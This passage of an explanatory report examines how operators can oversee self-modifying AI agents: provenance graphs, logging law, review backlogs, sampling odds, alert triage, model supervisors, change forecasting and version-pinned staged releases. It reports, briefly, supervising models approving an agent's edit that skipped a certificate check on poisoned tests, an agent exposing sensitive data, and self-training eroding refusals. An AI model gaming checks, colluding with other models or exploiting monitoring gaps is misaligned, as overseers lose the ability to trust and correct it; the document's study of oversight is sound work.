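An accountant would more likely start from a result, such as the price of rice in an order, than from a line of code. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that turns the record of an agent's session into a graph. The graph connects each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it through links with labels such as "produces," "checked by" and "supports." A reviewer can start from a claim, follow the links backward and open the original records at each step.

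In one of the two case studies, Codex added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. Codex reported a passing test run in its final message. The graph showed that the first version had passed its tests before Codex considered missing nodes, and that Codex then added a safeguard and a test for that case. The reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

Fixed software creates the underlying records by copying the session transcript, but a language model groups them and decides which evidence supports which claim. Kim and colleagues warn that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, and have not measured how often this happens. The tool finds files by reading commands and their output. If fetch_prices.py opened an old saved price list without printing the file's name, the graph could link the price of rice to the program but not to that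 file.

### The European logging duty

Some operators will soon have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify when a system may become dangerous or undergo a substantial modification. Some changes that an agent makes to itself could count as substantial modifications. The article does not require hash chains or any other specific protection against tampering.

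The duty was due to apply to many of these systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that orders olive oil would probably fall into neither group, so the wholesaler would have to decide for itself what to record.

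## Whether review can keep pace with generated code

A tamper-evident log helps the wholesaler only if someone reads it. An operator who relies on an agent because its past behavior looked fine is making an argument with three premises:

1. The record of what the agent did is complete at some boundary.
2. Someone competent reads the record in time to act on it.
3. The component that acts next is the one the record describes.

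If all three premises hold and the reader found nothing wrong, the operator has good reason to rely on the component for similar work. Each premise can fail when an agent writes and runs its own code.

### Choosing where the record must be complete

No record covers everything, and even system-level records miss the computation inside a program. Keeping every available record is also expensive. The opinion article *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients. It argues that the bank could not practically store and process every model call, reasoning step, tool call and message between agents. Other companies would also hold some of the data and not share it.

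The best reply is that the record has to be complete only for a step that the harm depends on. A stale price costs the wholesaler money only when an order goes out. Suppose one fixed program sends all the orders and logs each price, its date and the hash of the program that supplied it. This log might grow by a dozen lines a day, and it is complete as long as the agents have no other way to place an order, which a sandbox can ensure. The wholesaler can't tell from the log why a price was old, so it might also keep detailed records for a month and open them when an order looks wrong.

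Some engineers would rely on sandboxes and similar limits instead of monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen answer that setting limits requires someone to predict the failures, while monitoring is meant to catch the ones nobody predicted. The stale price case supports them, because every program involved stayed within its permissions. But limits also reduce the monitoring needed, since an agent with three permitted ways out of its sandbox needs fewer records than one with hundreds.

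### When changes arrive faster than reviews

If changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them, the backlog grows without limit. When λ changes arrive each day and reviewers can read μ, the backlog after t days is (λ − μ)t. With 30 changes a day and a capacity of 20, there are 200 unread changes after 20 working days, and a change made that evening waits 10 working days for review.

Review capacity must be well above the average number of incoming changes to keep delays short, because changes arrive unevenly. In the simplest queue model, where arrivals and reading times are both random, the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review is 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the number of changes reviewers can handle per day and λ is the average number that arrive per day. With a capacity of 20 changes a day, the average time is a tenth of a day for 10 arrivals per day, one day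 for 19, and ten days for 19.9.

The harm from delayed review depends on when changes take effect. If a change must wait for approval, a backlog only slows the work. The report agent's edits took effect the next time the script ran, so any edits waiting for review would already be in use. Even short delays can matter. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that, in March 2026, exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

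### A company that doubled its output

Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

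In April 2026, active developers at the company opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. Some of that rise had other causes, and when He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for changes that affected everyone in a given month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

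The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Much of the work moved to automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
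| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers, who did not become faster. The company was also a favorable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools.

The usual measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-labeled pull request, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

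These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If weaker review had let through many faults that broke the product, people would probably have reverted more changes. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, so the revert rate depends on two things:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that someone notices and reverts

The revert rate can stay the same while faults double. If 2% of changes are faulty and people revert half of them, the rate is 1%, and if 4% are faulty and people revert a quarter of them, it is still 1%. Nobody knows whether this happened at the company, although human reviews with comments did fall by almost half. He and his colleagues acknowledge that reverts and follow-up fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. For example, a stale price in a correctly formatted table could go unreverted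 for months.

### Reading a sample

An operator who can't read every change can read a random share of them. Suppose that each change has a probability f of review, that reviewers always recognize a bad change, and that k changes are bad. The chance of missing all k is (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ:

| Share reviewed | 1 bad change | 10 bad changes | 50 bad changes |
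|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad changes, the operator would need to read about 26% of all changes. Reviewers also miss some of the bad changes they read. If they recognize only half, the 40% in the table falls to 22%.

Catching one of ten mistakes is most useful when all ten have the same cause. If a line in the report agent's instructions put the same flaw into ten programs, finding one could lead the wholesaler to the other nine. If the ten mistakes are unrelated, the wholesaler will catch only 0.5 of them on average by reviewing a random 5% of programs, and the rest will stay in use. Random sampling is therefore much better suited to finding flaws that an agent repeats than a single damaging edit.

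Srikumar and Nguyen recommend sampling, with closer monitoring where the stakes are higher. They point out that network security teams log perhaps one packet in a thousand. Sampling at that rate can reveal a heavy flow of unusual traffic, but it would almost never catch a single bad change to a program, as the first row of the table shows.

The stakes of a generated change depend on what it can affect. A throwaway script in a tight sandbox may need no human review, but a person should always read an edit to an agent's instructions or to a tool that other agents call. A change's size is a poor guide to its stakes, since the edit that caused the stale price began as one sentence. Fixed software can sort changes by which file they touch and which components use it.

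### Too many alerts

People can also use automated checks to decide which changes to read. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a month, 10 of them harmful. A first check flags 90% of the harmful changes and 2% of the harmless ones. A slower second check examines only those flagged changes, and picks out 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total | Share harmful |
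|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first check | 9 | 200 | 209 | 4% |
| Flagged by both checks | 8 | 10 | 18 | about 44% |

With only the first check, about 24 of every 25 alerts are false, even though it flags just 2% of harmless changes. At 15 minutes each, the 209 alerts take 52 hours to review, far less than the 2,500 hours needed to read every change. But a reviewer faced with 200 false alarms may stop reading carefully before reaching the nine real ones. Adding the second check cuts the review time to four and a half hours, but one more harmful change is missed. The figures for the second check assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if both use similar models.

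Srikumar and Nguyen describe the same problem in security centers, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff report burnout. Resolving an alert about an agent can also take specialist knowledge. At the bank, a reviewer might have to decide whether an agent's judgment about a client was defensible or discriminatory.

Running a lightweight check first also saves computation. Anthropic once needed 23% more computation to check its models' output for policy violations as they produced it. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, using a lightweight check on all traffic and a more intensive analysis only on what it flags reduced the extra computation to about 1%.

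### Supervision by another model

If people can't keep up, another model might do some of the supervising. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tested this on models that set themselves programming and math tasks, solve them and train on the results. A separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reviewed the tasks, reasoning, answers and test results. It pointed out errors and risks but did not supply solutions, and a summary of its comments went into the prompt for later rounds. The table shows average attack success rates on three safety benchmarks, where lower is better:

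| Model | Original | After self-training | After supervised self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7% | 15.6% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 7.9% |

Self-training made the three Coder models easier to attack, and supervision fully reversed this for only one of them, but all six models did better with supervision than without it. On a separate test of whether past feedback leads a model to pursue good ratings, self-training cut Qwen3-8B's resistance from 61.0% to 34.1%, and supervision raised it to 73.2%. Adding fixed safety rules to the prompt accounted for part of the benefit, reducing Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 12.8% to 11.2%.

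Shi and colleagues also varied how often the supervisor reviewed the material. Averaged over safety, coding and math, reviewing 30% to 40% of it was enough to get most of the gain. Roesner and Kohno cite an earlier version of this work as evidence that even limited supervision, by a simulated human, greatly reduces the decline in safety. These results are more encouraging than the sampling arithmetic, probably because the supervisor's comments carried over to later rounds. A comment about one careless answer can prevent similar ones, whereas a reviewer who samples code removes only the bad changes in the sample.

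The experiments changed model weights, and no attacker tried to influence the supervisor. A supervising model can also share the goals of the system it reviews, as SICA's reviewers did when they approved skipping the certificate check.

### Forecasting what a change will do

A forecast made before testing could help reviewers decide which changes to read first. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added such a forecast to Hyperagents in October 2026. It looks for changes that will lower the agent's scores, which is narrower than looking for harmful changes in general. Each round works like this:

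1. The agent drafts a change to its own code.
2. A predictor, which is a program that calls a language model, reads the draft, the current agent's results and the history of earlier changes. It estimates the probability of each outcome on each task, such as a correct solution, a failed test or an unfinished run.
3. The system averages these estimates into a predicted score ŷ and subtracts b, the predictor's average overestimate so far. If ŷ − b is below the current agent's score, the agent sees the forecast and may revise its draft once.
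4. The system tests the result, whatever the forecast.

In one run, a draft contained a syntax error, and the predictor gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The agent repaired the error, and the new version solved 11 tasks.

On 166 coding problems that played no part in the search, the typical gain over the first agent was 13.25 percentage points with forecasts and 5.42 without them. Runs with forecasts used an average of 170 million tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 49 million for runs without them. When both had the same token budget, Xie and colleagues still found a 10.9% advantage for forecasts on a measure that rewards finding good agents early. But the forecasts themselves may not be responsible for the improvement. A version that asked the agent to reconsider every draft, without a forecast, performed so similarly that the difference could be chance.

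A more basic limitation is that the predictor would not help reviewers catch a change that skips the certificate check on poisoned tests. Such a change raises the score, so an accurate predictor would forecast an improvement and request no revision. The forecasts also did not replace any testing, and the agent typically requested 27 revisions in 40 rounds. The agent periodically rewrites the predictor, which gives operators another changing component to track, although the system accepts a new version only if it forecasts later results better than the old one.

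### Trust that belongs to a version

The third premise can fail even if someone reads a complete record on the day it is made, because behavior can drift later. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed three models through 500 steps of unrestricted self-training, and the share of harmful requests they refused fell by roughly 25 percentage points, to between 70% and 75%. A safety test run before that training would have been a poor guide to the models' behavior afterward.

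One remedy is to trust a specific version of an agent or tool instead of every version with the same name. The operator approves a list of hashes for the program, its settings, the agent's instructions, the harness and the model weights. Before each run, a program that the agent can't edit compares the current hashes with the list. If any hash differs, the approval lapses, and the system either runs the last approved version or gives the new one fewer permissions.

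The new version can regain trust through a staged release, a common practice in ordinary software. For version b940 of fetch_prices.py, the stages might be:

1. The new version runs in a sandbox and must pass the shared tests.
2. It runs each morning beside the approved version, 7c1e, and a program compares the two tables. The ordering agent uses only the approved one.
3. The ordering agent uses the new table for one supplier, with a limit on the size of each order.
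4. The operator approves the new hash for all orders, but keeps 7c1e available for rollback.

The second stage would expose the old price only if a website failed while both versions were running. If a failure happens on one morning in 30, a ten-day comparison has only a 29% chance of including one. The simulated outage described earlier is a better test, because the wholesaler doesn't have to wait for a real one.

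An agent's memory changes in almost every run, so its version keeps changing if memory counts as part of it. Leaving memory out is risky, though. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that collected experience while their model stayed fixed, and found that the accumulated memory alone made them less safe. The operator could approve a copy of the memory once a week and have the agent start every run from that copy. New notes would wait for the next approval. The agent would learn more slowly, but the operator would review only one set of changes a week, which would omit edits that cancel each other out.

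Rollback has to cover every part that changed. If the wholesaler restores 7c1e but leaves the line about last known prices in the report agent's instructions, the agent may make the same edit again. Rollback also can't recall an order that has already gone out, so the third stage limits the size of orders.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely staging is to catch a costly mistake. Suppose that staging an edit costs the wholesaler €20 in time and late reports, that 5% of such edits contain a mistake, and that each mistake would cost €1,000 in bad orders. If staging catches a share d of the mistakes, it saves an average of 0.05 × €1,000 × d, or €50d, per edit, so it pays for itself only if d is above 40%. Ten days of comparison that catch 29% of the mistakes would save €14.50, less than the €20 cost, while a simulated outage that raised the share to 90% would save €45. Even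 a cheap staged release would not be worthwhile for a script that runs once in a sandbox and can damage nothing of value.
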